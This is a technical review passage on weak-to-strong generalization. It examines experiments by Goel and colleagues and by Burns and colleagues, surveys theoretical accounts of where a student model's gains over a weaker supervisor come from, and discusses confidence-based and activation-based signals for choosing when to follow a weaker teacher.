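If students learn from complementary knowledge, they should gain more from supervisors whose mistakes differ from their own. Goel and colleagues measured the similarity between each supervisor and the starting student with CAPA, their chance-adjusted measure of agreement. Similarity and gain correlated at −0.85, so students tended to gain more on tasks where the two models differed more. After controlling for the accuracy gap between the supervisor and the student, the correlation was −0.35. Similarity therefore accounts for 72% of the variation in gain before the control, and 12% of the variation that remains after it.

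Elicitation alone could produce a strong negative correlation between the student's gain and its similarity to the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor scores 80% on two tasks and teaches the student nothing new, but the student could reach 90% on both if training drew out its full ability. On one task the student starts by guessing at 50%, so its errors are unrelated to the supervisor's and similarity is near zero. It can gain 40 points. On the other task it starts at 85% and shares most of the supervisor's errors, so similarity is high and it can gain only 5 points.

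Controlling for the accuracy gap removes only part of this effect. The control accounts for how far the student starts behind the supervisor, but elicitation depends on how far the student starts below its own full ability. Goel and colleagues report that the remaining correlation is significant (p < 0.01). But they also found that similarity depends mostly on the task and varies little between pairs of models, so the 180 runs are closer to 15 independent observations. With 15 observations, a correlation of −0.35 could easily be due to chance.

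Even a reliable correlation would not show which differences between supervisor and student produce the gain. The accuracy gap fixes the difference between the numbers of positive and negative flips. So at fixed accuracies, a less similar supervisor has more positive flips (correct answers on questions the student gets wrong) and equally many more negative flips (mistakes on questions the student gets right). The student might gain by learning the correct answers, or only because it does not copy mistakes that fit no pattern it can easily learn.

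Burns and colleagues showed that how easily a student can copy its supervisor has a large effect on how much it improves on that supervisor. They trained linear classifiers on a language model's activations for science questions. When the supervisor used only some of the student's input features, the student could reproduce its answers exactly and barely improved on them. When the researchers instead used correct labels and flipped some at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, the student became much more accurate than its labels. However, these noisy labels came from the answer key, so they were also right on many questions that the student would have missed.

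In another experiment, they kept the same supervisor and changed only how easy its labels were to copy. They added a sentence to every prompt that stated the supervisor's answer and asked the student what it thought. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and with the confidence term it fell from about 0.8 to 0.05. The supervisor's knowledge hadn't changed, so that knowledge alone can't explain why students normally beat their supervisor. To do so, a student has to avoid copying some of the supervisor's errors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves for linear students that a supervisor's value depends on which of its errors the student inherits.

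### Splitting the test inputs

Goel and colleagues ran a more specific test. They divided the test inputs into four regions by whether the supervisor and the strong elicited model were each right, and measured the trained student's accuracy in each region. Where only the elicited model was right, the student scored 71.9%. They attribute this to elicitation, since the student could not have copied those answers from the supervisor. Where only the supervisor was right, the student scored 42.2%, which they attribute to complementary knowledge.

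These comparable-looking percentages come from regions of very different sizes. Only the elicited model was right on about 10.0% of inputs, and only the supervisor was right on 2.9%. Multiplying each region's size by the student's accuracy there gives its contribution to the student's overall accuracy.

| Region | Approximate share of test inputs | Trained student's accuracy | Contribution in points |
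|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 76.3% | 97.2% | 74.2 |
| Only the elicited model right | 10.0% | 71.9% | 7.2 |
| Only the supervisor right | 2.9% | 42.2% | 1.2 |
| Both wrong | 10.8% | 12.2% | 1.3 |

The contributions in this approximate calculation add up to 83.9% instead of the reported 82.5%, because it multiplies averages even though the regions vary in size between tasks. An error of about a point does not change the comparison. The student gave about six times as many correct answers where only the elicited model was right as where only the supervisor was right. Even if the student had learned every answer that only the supervisor got right, without losing any others, its accuracy would have been only about 1.7 points higher.

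The table also counts all of the student's correct answers after training, including those it had before. Outside the region where both models are right, the trained student's correct answers contribute about 9.7 points, while guessing between two options would contribute about 11.9. If the starting student did roughly as well as guessing on these harder inputs, the entire gain of 7.4 points came from inputs that both models get right. Correct answers on those inputs could come from the supervisor's knowledge or the student's latent ability, and the split can't distinguish the two. Measuring the starting student's accuracy in each region would show where the gain occurred.

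### Other sources for the supervisor's extra answers

The 42.2% is the main evidence that students learn something beyond elicitation, but the supervisor's advantage might come from the correct labels it was trained on rather than from its own pretraining. Goel and colleagues largely meet this objection by fine-tuning the elicited model on the same half of the data, so extra labels can't explain the cases where only the supervisor is right. The two models may still have learned different things from the same labels, partly by chance.

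Luck is a more serious problem. Goel and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on the other half of the data, with correct labels, changed 10–11% of its predictions. They use this to explain why the student was right on 12% of the inputs that both models got wrong, and they treat the rest of the 42.2% as mostly transferred knowledge.

But a second run of the elicited model would correct far more than 12% of the first run's errors. With two options, every changed prediction either corrects an error or introduces one. If accuracy stays the same, half of the changes are corrections, or about 5.5% of all inputs when 11% change. The elicited model was wrong on 13.7% of inputs, so a second run would correct about 40% of its errors. This estimate is rough because the 10–11% covers small and large models together, and the large models' predictions may change less.

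Still, 40% is only slightly below the 42.2% that Goel and colleagues credit to the supervisor. The rate for a second run could be higher on inputs that the supervisor gets right, because these are probably easier than inputs that both models get wrong. A student might therefore score 42.2% on those inputs even if it learned nothing from its supervisor beyond what another run on correct labels would have produced.

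The supervisor's labels clearly influenced the student. On examples the elicited model got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time when the supervisor was right and 12.2% of the time when the supervisor was also wrong. But some or all of that difference may come from wrong labels preventing corrections that a second run would have made, rather than from right labels adding new ones.

The two-option format also makes it easy to mistake copying for learning, because a student that disagrees with the elicited model where that model is wrong is automatically right. Where the elicited model was right, the student disagreed with it on 2.8% of inputs when the supervisor agreed with it and on 28.1% when the supervisor disagreed. Where the elicited model was wrong, these rates were 12.2% and 42.2%. The supervisor's disagreement thus raised the student's disagreement rate by about 25 points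 where disagreeing was wrong and by 30 where it was right. Because the elicited model is right much more often than it is wrong, following the supervisor gave the student a wrong answer on up to 2.8% of all inputs and a right one on up to 1.2%.

Results for individual pairs also suggest that students differ mainly in how closely they copy their supervisors. Of the three students, Gemma-2-9B scored highest where only the supervisor was right (47% on average) and lowest where only the elicited model was right (70%). Qwen2.5-7B scored lowest in the first case (38%) and highest in the second (74%). Among the supervisors, Phi-2 passed on the most correct answers, but its students also did worst where it was wrong and the elicited model was right. More useful knowledge in Phi-2 would not explain why its students lost accuracy there.

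Goel and colleagues also applied the four-way split to the student's training examples, which neither the supervisor nor the elicited model had seen before.

| Region | Student's accuracy on training examples | Student's accuracy on test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Only the elicited model right | 56% | 72% |
| Only the supervisor right | 59% | 42% |
| Both wrong | 9% | 12% |

On the training examples, the student adopted the supervisor's correct answers slightly more often than it resisted the supervisor's mistakes. Chance variation between runs could not explain this, so the labels did affect the student's answers. But the student could have memorised labels for particular examples without learning anything general. On new inputs where the supervisor and the elicited model disagreed, the student's answers moved back towards the elicited model's. This improved its accuracy where the supervisor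 was wrong but reduced it where only the supervisor was right.

### A control for the remaining objections

Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity results are correlations and do not establish a cause. The most useful addition to the four-way split would be several more runs of the elicited model. Some of these runs would define the regions, and counting an input as an error only if most of them got it wrong would remove many chance errors. The other runs would train on the second half of the data, as the student does, but with correct labels instead of the supervisor's. If the weak-to-strong student beat their accuracy on inputs where only the supervisor is right, that would show that the supervisor's labels contain something that repeated elicitation does not recover.

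To test whether the smaller model's own knowledge was responsible for the gain, the experiment also needs a different supervisor for comparison. A researcher could fine-tune a copy of the student's base model on only a few correct labels, until its accuracy matches the smaller model's 79%. This copy has no pretraining knowledge that the student lacks. If its students do as well as the smaller model's students, including on the inputs where only the smaller model is right, the gain did not require the smaller model's knowledge. The researcher should also check how easy each supervisor's errors are to copy, since this alone can change the result.

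The most direct test is to edit the labels. In about 145 of the 5,000 examples in the student's half of the data, the supervisor should be right and the elicited model wrong. The researcher would replace those labels with wrong ones and correct the same number of the supervisor's mistakes elsewhere, so that the labels' overall accuracy stays the same. A comparison run would do the same, except that the 145 correct labels it replaces would be chosen at random. If the first run lowers the student's accuracy more than the comparison run does on new inputs where only the supervisor is right, the student had been learning from the supervisor's extra correct answers.

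With so few examples, the effect would be small. The test set has only about 145 inputs of this kind per task, so a single run would have a margin of error of about 8 points. The experiment would therefore need many seeds and tasks. It would also work better with ten answer options than with two, because with ten, a student that merely disagreed with the elicited model would usually still be wrong.

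## Theories of where weak-to-strong gains come from

Researchers have difficulty separating the supervisor's knowledge from the student's in experiments because nobody knows exactly what either model has learned. In a mathematical model, they can specify that knowledge and prove what the student will learn. These theories differ in what the supervisor contributes. In some, its labels only identify the task, and the student gains by not copying its errors. In others, the labels teach the student a new pattern or bring out one it had partly learned in pretraining.

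### Errors the student cannot copy

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study models that predict a number, such as a quality score. The student's pretrained features stay fixed, and fine-tuning only chooses how to turn them into a prediction. The distance between two functions is their mean squared difference:

$$d(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]$$

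Write $f^*$ for the truth and $f_w$ for the supervisor. Training gives the student $f_{sw}$, the function closest to $f_w$ among those it can compute. The main result is

$$d(f_{sw}, f^*) \le d(f_w, f^*) - d(f_{sw}, f_w)$$

The last term, called the misfit, is the student's remaining disagreement with the supervisor. The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least that amount.

Suppose the data consist of two equally common wordings of the same answer, and both deserve a score of 4. The student has identical features for both, so it has to give them the same score.

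| | First wording | Second wording | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Supervisor | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Student | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The student's scores differ from the supervisor's by 2 on each wording, so the misfit, or mean squared difference, is 4. The supervisor's error of 5 equals the student's error of 1 plus this misfit, by Pythagoras' theorem. If we plot each pair of scores as a point, the pairs the student can produce form a line that also contains the truth. Training picks the point on that line nearest to the supervisor's, so the segment joining the two points meets the line at a right angle. The student drops the difference between the wordings, which is the part of the supervisor's error that its features cannot express, but keeps the part they can express, an average score that is 1 too high.

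The general proof expands the square:

$$d(f_w,f^*) = d(f_{sw},f^*) + d(f_{sw},f_w) + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f^*-f_{sw})(f_{sw}-f_w)\big]$$

The last term cannot be negative. If it were, a small step from the student towards the truth would also bring it closer to the supervisor, but training has already found the closest function. This argument assumes that the student's options form a convex set, which contains every weighted average of its members, so the small step stays in the set. If the student could only give scores of 4 or 5.5, it would choose 5.5. Its gain of 2.75 would then be smaller than the misfit of 4.25, and the theorem would fail.

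The student must also be able to represent the true function, at least approximately. Otherwise the misfit may measure the student's own errors. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the models, so that the one with better features was the supervisor, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy. The same thing happened without a swap when they pretrained both models on very little data, because the smaller one then learned better features. A large misfit therefore indicates a gain only if the student has the better features, and the misfit alone can't show whether it does.

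In simulations where the students outperformed their supervisors, the gain was almost exactly equal to the misfit. The match was looser when the researchers predicted how readily molecules dissolve in fat, using eight supervisors of different sizes. Subtracting the misfit from a supervisor's error gives a predicted error for its student. The students' actual errors were 0.04 to 0.17 higher than predicted, on errors of around 1.1. The supervisor with the lowest predicted student error did produce the best student.

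*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classifiers trained with cross-entropy. It also relaxes the need for a convex set by letting the student combine $k$ models, which adds an error term that shrinks as $k$ grows. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for classifiers, the gain is at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement. Training reduces this disagreement, so the upper limit on the gain falls as the student fits the weak labels more closely.

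### Correct neighbours and missing labels

A student may be able to copy its supervisor's mistakes only by making other mistakes. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses this idea to explain two effects. In label correction, the student becomes more accurate than its training labels. In coverage expansion, it does well on inputs the supervisor left unlabelled.

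Their example is a rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and gives no label otherwise. A student that only counts words can copy the rule exactly and gain nothing. The researchers instead used SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that gives similar features to sentences with similar meanings. The rule would label a review that calls a film "an incredible waste of time" positive and one that calls it "a horrible waste of time" negative. A student that treats the two alike has to disagree with one of these labels. If most similar reviews are labeled correctly, it will label both negative and so correct the rule's mistake on the first.

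The theory calls similar inputs neighbours and measures how well the correctly labelled inputs connect to the mislabelled ones. Take any large enough group that makes up a share $p$ of the correctly labelled inputs in a class. If its neighbours always make up more than a share $cp$ of the mislabelled ones, the data have expansion $c$. Let $\alpha$ be the supervisor's error rate in that class, $\delta$ the student's rate of disagreement with the labels, and $r$ the share of inputs that have a neighbour to which the student gives a different answer. If $\delta$ and $r$ are not too large, then

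$$\text{student's error} \le \delta + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,r$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, $c = 0.8$, $\delta = 0.15$ and $r = 0.02$, the student's error is at most 12%, compared with the supervisor's 20%. Without expansion, the bound would exceed 35%.

Lang and colleagues estimated these quantities for the film reviews, using a paraphrasing model and GPT-4 to generate neighbours. The student's figures are the worst of five training runs.

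| Reviews | Expansion | Rule's error | Student's disagreement with the rule | Bound on student's error | Student's error | Student's error without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 29% | 37% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected many of the rule's labels on negative reviews, where expansion was high. On positive reviews, it disagreed with the rule on up to 29% of them but was no more accurate than the rule, so disagreeing with the rule does not always mean correcting it. The student also labeled slightly more reviews negative than the rule did in both classes, which may partly explain its success on the negative ones.

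The last column shows coverage expansion, since random guessing would give an error of 50%. In the theory's best case, with $c = 1$ and a student that always treats neighbours alike, the student's error on unlabelled inputs is at most $(\delta-\alpha)/(1-2\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of the supervisor's labels that are wrong and $\delta$ is the share the student disagrees with. A perfect student would disagree with only the wrong labels, so any disagreement beyond $\alpha$ must come from the student's own errors. If the supervisor mislabels 20% and the student disagrees on 23%, the student's error on the unlabelled inputs is at most 5%.

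### Noise that averages out

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that a student can outperform its supervisor even if both models have features good enough for the task. The supervisor makes errors because it learned from a limited number of noisy labels. Suppose it recognises a car's brand from the shape of the car, and the student can recognise it from the logo. The noisy labels cause the supervisor to link some shapes to the wrong brands. The resulting mistakes have almost nothing to do with logos, so for the student they act like random noise and average out over many cars.

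Both models are linear functions of fixed features. The supervisor's relevant features span $d_w$ dimensions and the student's span $d_s$, with an overlap of $d_\cap$. The supervisor learns from $n$ labels with noise variance $\sigma^2$, then labels $N$ inputs for the student. For features with a Gaussian distribution, the errors caused by noise are

$$V_{\text{supervisor}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d_w}{n-d_w-1}, \qquad V_{\text{student}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n-d_w-1}\left(d_\cap + \frac{d_s}{N}(d_w-d_\cap)\right)$$

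The student inherits all of the supervisor's noise in the dimensions the two models share, however many inputs the supervisor labels. In the supervisor's other dimensions, the noise shrinks by a factor of $d_s/N$. If the supervisor has $d_w = 200$ dimensions, the student has $d_s = 100$, and the supervisor labels $N = 1{,}000$ inputs, an overlap of 10 dimensions leaves the student with 14.5% of the supervisor's noise error, and an overlap of 90 leaves 50.5%. If both models use the same features, the formula gives no gain.

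In simulations, the student beat its supervisor with both of these overlaps. But with the larger overlap, it did worse than the same student trained directly on the supervisor's $n$ original labels. With very little label noise, the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor, because averaging does not remove errors caused by the supervisor's inadequate features.

A student can also reduce noise when it uses the same features as its supervisor. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* analyses this case with ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. If the supervisor's penalty was too weak, it fitted some of the noise in its labels, and a student with a suitable penalty can often undo part of this. If the supervisor's penalty was already ideal or too strong, the student cannot do better this way. It can still beat even a well-tuned supervisor if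 pretraining has given it a direction close to the correct one and its penalty favours that direction, in which case the improvement comes from pretraining.

### Labels that teach a new pattern

In the theories so far, the student's features are already good enough and the labels only guide how it uses them. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also contains a model in which the supervisor teaches the student a feature. The correct output is the sum of an easy part and a hard part, each of which depends on one direction in the input:

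$$y = \sigma_e(\beta_e \cdot x) + \sigma_h(\beta_h \cdot x)$$

The paper compares this to holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. Vocabulary and grammar are easy to learn but specific to the language, while logical reasoning is hard to learn but useful for many tasks.

Here, the "easy" part is the part with a linear trend, meaning a correlation between the output and a direction in the input. The first step of training picks up only linear trends, so it misses the hard part, which has none. For a standard normal variable $z$, the function $z$ has a linear trend, but $z^2-1$ does not, because it takes the same value at $z$ and $-z$.

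The supervisor is a two-layer network with random starting parameters. After one training step on correct outputs, its first layer responds to the easy direction but not to the hard one. The student learned the hard direction in pretraining, and after one training step on the supervisor's outputs, it responds to both. The theorem covers only this step, and longer training on those outputs could make the student stop responding to the hard direction.

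The supervisor has taught the student something, but the student could presumably have learned the easy direction just as quickly from correct labels. The supervisor's knowledge is new relative to what the student knew at the start, but not relative to what the strong elicited model knows.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) examines which training inputs could produce weak-to-strong gains. It divides inputs into those with only an easy pattern, only a hard pattern, or both. The weak supervisor can use only the easy pattern. In film reviews, the easy pattern might be a word like "incredible" and the hard one a subtle tone of admiration. When a review has both, the supervisor labels it correctly because of the word, and the student can learn from that label what the tone means. The student can then classify reviews that have only the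 tone, which the supervisor classifies poorly. The share of inputs with both patterns is called the overlap density.

Their theorem builds on the one about neighbours. Let $\varepsilon$ be the supervisor's error on the hard-only inputs and $\delta_h$ the student's disagreement with it there. On the overlap inputs that the supervisor labels correctly, let $\delta_o$ be the disagreement and $r$ the share on which the student is not consistent between neighbours. Then

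$$\text{student's error on hard-only inputs} \le \varepsilon + \delta_h - 2c\,\varepsilon\,(1-\delta_o-r)$$

Here $c$ measures how well the overlap inputs connect to the mislabelled hard-only ones. If the supervisor is wrong on half of the hard-only inputs, with $\delta_h = 0.5$, $c = 0.8$ and $\delta_o = r = 0.05$, the student's error is at most 28%. Lowering $c$ raises this limit, and below about 0.56 the theorem no longer guarantees any gain.

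Shin and colleagues tested the idea on 19 language datasets, with a Qwen1.5 supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a linear classifier on the activations of Llama 3 8B as the student. Real inputs aren't labeled as easy or hard, so they estimated the groups. They classed inputs as hard-only if the supervisor was unsure about them, and as overlap if the supervisor was confident but the activations resembled those of hard-only inputs. The student generally improved as they raised the share of overlap inputs in the training set. On some datasets, its accuracy rose from below the supervisor's to near that of a student trained on correct labels.

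However, the method puts the supervisor's least confident labels in the non-overlap group, so raising the share of overlap inputs probably also makes the labels more accurate, which would help the student under any theory. A simulation with known groups gives cleaner evidence, because extra overlap inputs helped mainly on the hard-only test inputs, as the theory predicts.

### What pretraining has to supply

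Two theories from 2026 describe more exactly what a student must already know for weak labels to work. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyzes a student with only partial knowledge of the target task. The correct output is a sum over several tasks, each depending on its own direction $\theta_k$ in the $d$-dimensional input space. Pretraining has narrowed each direction to a smaller space of $s$ dimensions but has not found the direction itself. The supervisor is a small network that has learned the direction for one task.

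The student generates inputs that lie mostly in the right $s$-dimensional space, and the supervisor scores them. Awano and Suzuki prove that after about $s^{3/2}$ training steps, up to logarithmic factors, a fixed share of the student's neurons for that task satisfy

$$\theta \cdot w \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

where $w$ is a neuron's direction and $\theta$ the correct one, both of length one. The number of steps depends on $s$ and not on $d$, so pretraining makes the search much shorter. In a simulation with $d = 1{,}024$ and $s = 128$, $\theta \cdot w$ reached about 0.95 within 10,000 steps, and the neurons for a second task kept their direction. Fine-tuning on correct outputs for inputs from all 1,024 dimensions had not finished after 20 million steps, and it pulled the second task's neurons towards the first task.

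Awano and Suzuki call this elicitation, but the supervisor provides the direction that pretraining left open. The guarantee also does not cover values of $\epsilon$ below the supervisor's error. The student beats its supervisor by keeping its other skills, not by becoming more accurate on the supervisor's task, which is a weaker result than a positive PGR. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning also does not show that weak labels are better than correct ones, because the two methods used different inputs and processed the labels differently.

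Yao and colleagues, who tested checkpoints from language model pretraining, also prove a theorem in which the student starts much closer to the answer. Their task depends on one hidden direction $v^*$. They model pretraining as principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the inputs vary most, and assume that this direction is close to $v^*$. Without this pretraining, a student with random parameters learns almost nothing from a number of examples proportional to the input dimension, even if every label is correct.

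Near the correct direction, the weak labels still push the student the right way. For a student with direction $w$ and average loss $L$ on the weak labels,

$$\nabla L(w)\cdot(w - v^*) \ge \mu\|w-v^*\|^2 - \phi\|w-v^*\|$$

where $\mu$ measures the pull of the correct answer and $\phi$ limits how much the supervisor's errors can distort it. When the student is further than $\phi/\mu$ from the correct direction, the right side is positive and an average training step brings it closer. Within that distance, the supervisor's errors can cancel the pull, so progress stalls.

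For the paper's three example functions, the proof guarantees this behaviour only within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the correct direction, although simulations suggest it can extend to about 50 degrees. In the guaranteed range, weak-label training is close to pure elicitation because the direction found in pretraining is already almost correct, up to sign. The weak labels first determine whether that direction or its opposite is right, which principal component analysis cannot do, and then provide a small correction.

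In this model, the student can copy its supervisor exactly because both compute the same kind of function, and an exact copy fits the weak labels best. In the simulations, well-pretrained students quickly beat the supervisor and then slowly fell back towards its error. The gain therefore depends on stopping training in time, whereas in the misfit theorem the student keeps its gain because it cannot express some of the supervisor's errors.

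The checkpoint experiments add some evidence that the student already has the knowledge before weak-to-strong training. On a harmlessness test with Pythia, the accuracy of a linear classifier on each checkpoint's activations accounted for about 90% of the variation in weak-to-strong performance. But the weak-to-strong students were also linear classifiers on fixed activations, so a close match is not surprising.

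### Two meanings of "difference helps"

Most of these theories predict that a student gains more from a supervisor unlike itself, but which differences matter depends on the theory. In the misfit theorem and the analysis by Dong and colleagues, the student benefits when the supervisor's mistakes depend on things the student's features do not express. In the theories of overlap density and of easy and hard directions, the student benefits when the supervisor's correct answers rely on a pattern the student has not yet learned to use.

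Goel and colleagues took the correlation as evidence of complementary knowledge, but it fits both explanations. Dong and colleagues cite it as consistent with their own theory, in which the supervisor has no knowledge that the student needs.

Replacing the overlap inputs in the training set with the same number of easy-only ones could distinguish the two explanations. Label accuracy would stay about the same, because the supervisor labels both kinds about equally well. Students' accuracy on hard-only inputs should fall towards the supervisor's if they learn hard patterns from overlap inputs, but should hardly change if they gain by averaging out noise. The neighbour theory of Lang and colleagues would also predict a fall, because the overlap inputs can be the correctly labelled neighbours that hard-only inputs need.

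The four-region experiment cannot settle this question because it tests for knowledge that the student could not have learned from correct labels, and none of these theories attributes such knowledge to the supervisor. If a careful version of the experiment found it, all of the theories would be missing a source of gain.

### How far the results apply to large language models

The misfit theorem and the noise analysis assume that the student's features stay fixed. This is accurate when developers train only a final linear layer, and the functions the student can learn then form a convex set. It is less accurate when they train the whole network, which Burns and colleagues found gives better results. The set is then no longer convex, because a single network of the same size generally can't compute the average of two networks' outputs. Charikar and colleagues found that the gain still roughly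 followed the misfit in some experiments with non-convex sets, but they have no proof for that case.

Dong and colleagues argue that fine-tuning often changes a large network so little that it behaves almost like a linear model with one feature per parameter. If so, their analysis would also cover training the whole network. This argument cannot explain gains from learning new features. The theories that include feature learning use two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs. Their proofs establish that neurons point in the right direction, but not that the finished model gives better answers. Awano and Suzuki leave out training the second layer, which turns the features into an output. They note that the supervisor's labels contain no signal for the other tasks, so ordinary training of that layer would shrink those tasks' output weights to zero even though the features survive.

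Squared error also differs from accuracy. If a student raises its score for the correct one of two answers from 0.6 to 0.9, its squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.01, but its answer stays the same. A guaranteed reduction in squared error may therefore correct no mistakes. The cross-entropy versions have the same limitation, because they also bound a loss rather than the number of mistakes.

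## Choosing when to follow a weaker supervisor without an answer key

Selective transfer works best when someone knows which inputs the weaker model gets right and the stronger one gets wrong. On ImageNet, the labels identify these inputs. But a developer with correct labels for every input could train the stronger model on them and would hardly need a weaker supervisor. Weak supervision matters most on tasks where nobody can check the answers, so the developer has to decide from indirect evidence when the stronger model should follow the weaker one.

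### How good the choice has to be

Let $r_+$ and $r_-$ again be the rates of positive and negative flips. A selection rule sends a share $s_+$ of the positive flips and a share $s_-$ of the negative flips to the teacher, and the student keeps its own answer on the rest. If the student learns exactly what the rule selects, its transfer gain is $s_+ r_+ - s_- r_-$, so following the teacher pays only if

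$$\frac{s_+}{s_-} > \frac{r_-}{r_+}$$

The right side is about 1.7 for ViT-S and ViT-T, 3.4 for the language models that Goel and colleagues tested, and 11 for a student with 80% accuracy, a teacher with 60% and positive flips on 2% of inputs. On ImageNet, choosing the more confident model meant following the teacher on 72% of positive flips and 9% of negative flips, a ratio of 8. At these rates, ViT-S would gain 2.6 points of accuracy, but the 80% student would lose half a point.

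Forgetting makes a net gain even harder to achieve. If ViT-S learned only a tenth of the 2.6 points, forgetting 0.4% of the images that both models classify correctly would erase the gain.

Most signals give each input a score, and the developer chooses a threshold. A score's AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The table gives the largest possible gain, in percentage points, for a score that separates positive from negative flips. It assumes that the scores for each kind of flip follow bell curves of equal width and that the developer has found the best threshold.

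| AUROC | Positive flips 4.6%, negative 7.9% | Positive flips 2%, negative 22% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

Published AUROCs usually measure how well a score separates one model's right answers from its wrong ones, which is an easier task. ViT-S is right on 94% of the images that ViT-T gets right, and wrong on 68% of those that ViT-T gets wrong. If we draw one of ViT-T's right answers and one of its wrong answers at random, there is only a 2% chance that they are a positive flip and a negative flip. A score that measured only how easy a photograph is could therefore have a high AUROC but be useless for choosing between the two models.

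### What unlabelled data cannot settle

No signal works on every task, because the same unlabelled data can fit both a truth under which the student beats its supervisor and one under which it does worse. Li and Cai prove this for linear students with an example of two supervisors and two possible truths. The inputs, the supervisors' labels and the students trained on them are identical under both truths. Under one truth, the first supervisor has a squared error of 3.25 and its student has a higher error of 4.25. Under the other, the supervisor's error is 11.25 and the student's is lower, at 8.25. Any procedure that predicts without correct labels whether the student will beat its supervisor is therefore wrong at least half the time under one of the two truths.

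Even a few correct labels help a lot in this setting. When a developer is choosing the best mix of several supervisors, the expected extra error from a bad choice shrinks in proportion to $k/n$, where $n$ is the number of correct labels and $k$ is at most the number of supervisors minus one. This error does not depend on the student's size. Deciding on which inputs to follow a single supervisor is harder, because each kind of input may need its own labels.

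A label-free signal therefore has to rely on a pattern found on other tasks, such as a link between confidence and correctness, and that pattern may not hold on the new task.

### Confidence

Using confidence to decide when to follow the teacher worked for ImageNet models that had learned from the same photographs and labels. Sumit, Srizon and colleagues (2026) tested it on summaries of Bangla news articles in *When Does Knowledge Distillation Hurt?* and got poor results. A weak teacher cannot explain them, because the teacher had 247 million parameters and was much better than the student, which had 60 million.

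For each of 5,000 training articles, researchers compared the direction of the distillation loss gradient with that of the loss gradient on 300 validation articles. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, a small training step on that article should also lower the validation loss. For 51.3% of the articles, the gradients did not point in broadly the same direction. Plain distillation hardly changed the student's ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the reference summary (0.2368, compared with 0.2365 without a teacher). Three measures of the teacher's confidence each explained less than 1% of the variation in whether an article helped, and weighting articles by confidence gave a ROUGE-L of 0.2364.

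An article that is unhelpful at one point in training may help at another, so the 51.3% need not be a fixed set of bad examples. The alignment scores were spread almost evenly around zero, as they would be if the teacher's outputs had no consistent relation to the validation loss.

Sumit and colleagues did much better with a gate trained to predict the alignment scores from 13 features of each article, which raised ROUGE-L to 0.2541. But computing those scores requires reference summaries. Their best student, which scored 0.2587, was trained with a second teacher and used confidence to weight each token instead of each article. In 15 other languages, the token weights alone gave an average gain of only 0.0018.

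### Position in an answer

Two studies of mathematical reasoning examined where in a solution a student can trust its teacher. In both, the teacher is a copy of the student that also sees the answer or a reference solution.

In *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied points in correct solutions where the teacher was undecided about the next token. They had the student continue from each token the teacher favoured and checked whether it still reached the right answer. The unreliable points mostly came early in the solution, and position separated them from the harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.83 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.95). Measures of the teacher's uncertainty reached at most 0.57. A teacher is often undecided because several continuations would work. The result for position rests on only 8 unreliable points out of 279. Giving later tokens more weight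 in training raised scores on two AIME competitions by about one point each.

The pattern reverses in wrong solutions. In *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) cut student solutions off at different points and had the teacher finish them. As the cut moved later, the teacher's accuracy stayed about the same if the student's solution was heading for the right answer, but fell if it was heading for a wrong one. Wang and colleagues therefore train on the whole of a correct solution but only the opening of an incorrect one. This requires a program that checks the final answer, so position in the solution cannot replace an answer key.

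### Predicting who is right

The best results come from using the teacher's internal activations. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from these activations whether the teacher's answer is correct. They used labelled questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, then applied the network to five other multiple-choice tests, where its AUROC was 0.92 for one of the teachers. The students trained only on the answers the network rated most likely to be correct. The table gives average accuracy over the five tests for the largest student in each family.

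| Training labels | OLMo2-13B, taught by OLMo2-1B (43.1%) | Qwen3-14B, taught by Qwen3-0.6B (52.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Teacher's answers, chosen at random | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Teacher's most confident answers | 75.1% | 85.7% |
| Teacher's most trusted answers | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Correct answers | 81.2% | 87.0% |

Both students started far ahead of their teachers and still gained about as much as they would have from correct labels. But they probably learned little that only the teacher knew. The questions that a very weak model answers correctly with high trust tend to be easy ones, which the student could mostly answer already, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe the selection as favouring easy examples. Such labels can safely bring out the student's ability, but they may leave out most of the positive flips. The network also became less reliable when the answer format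 changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

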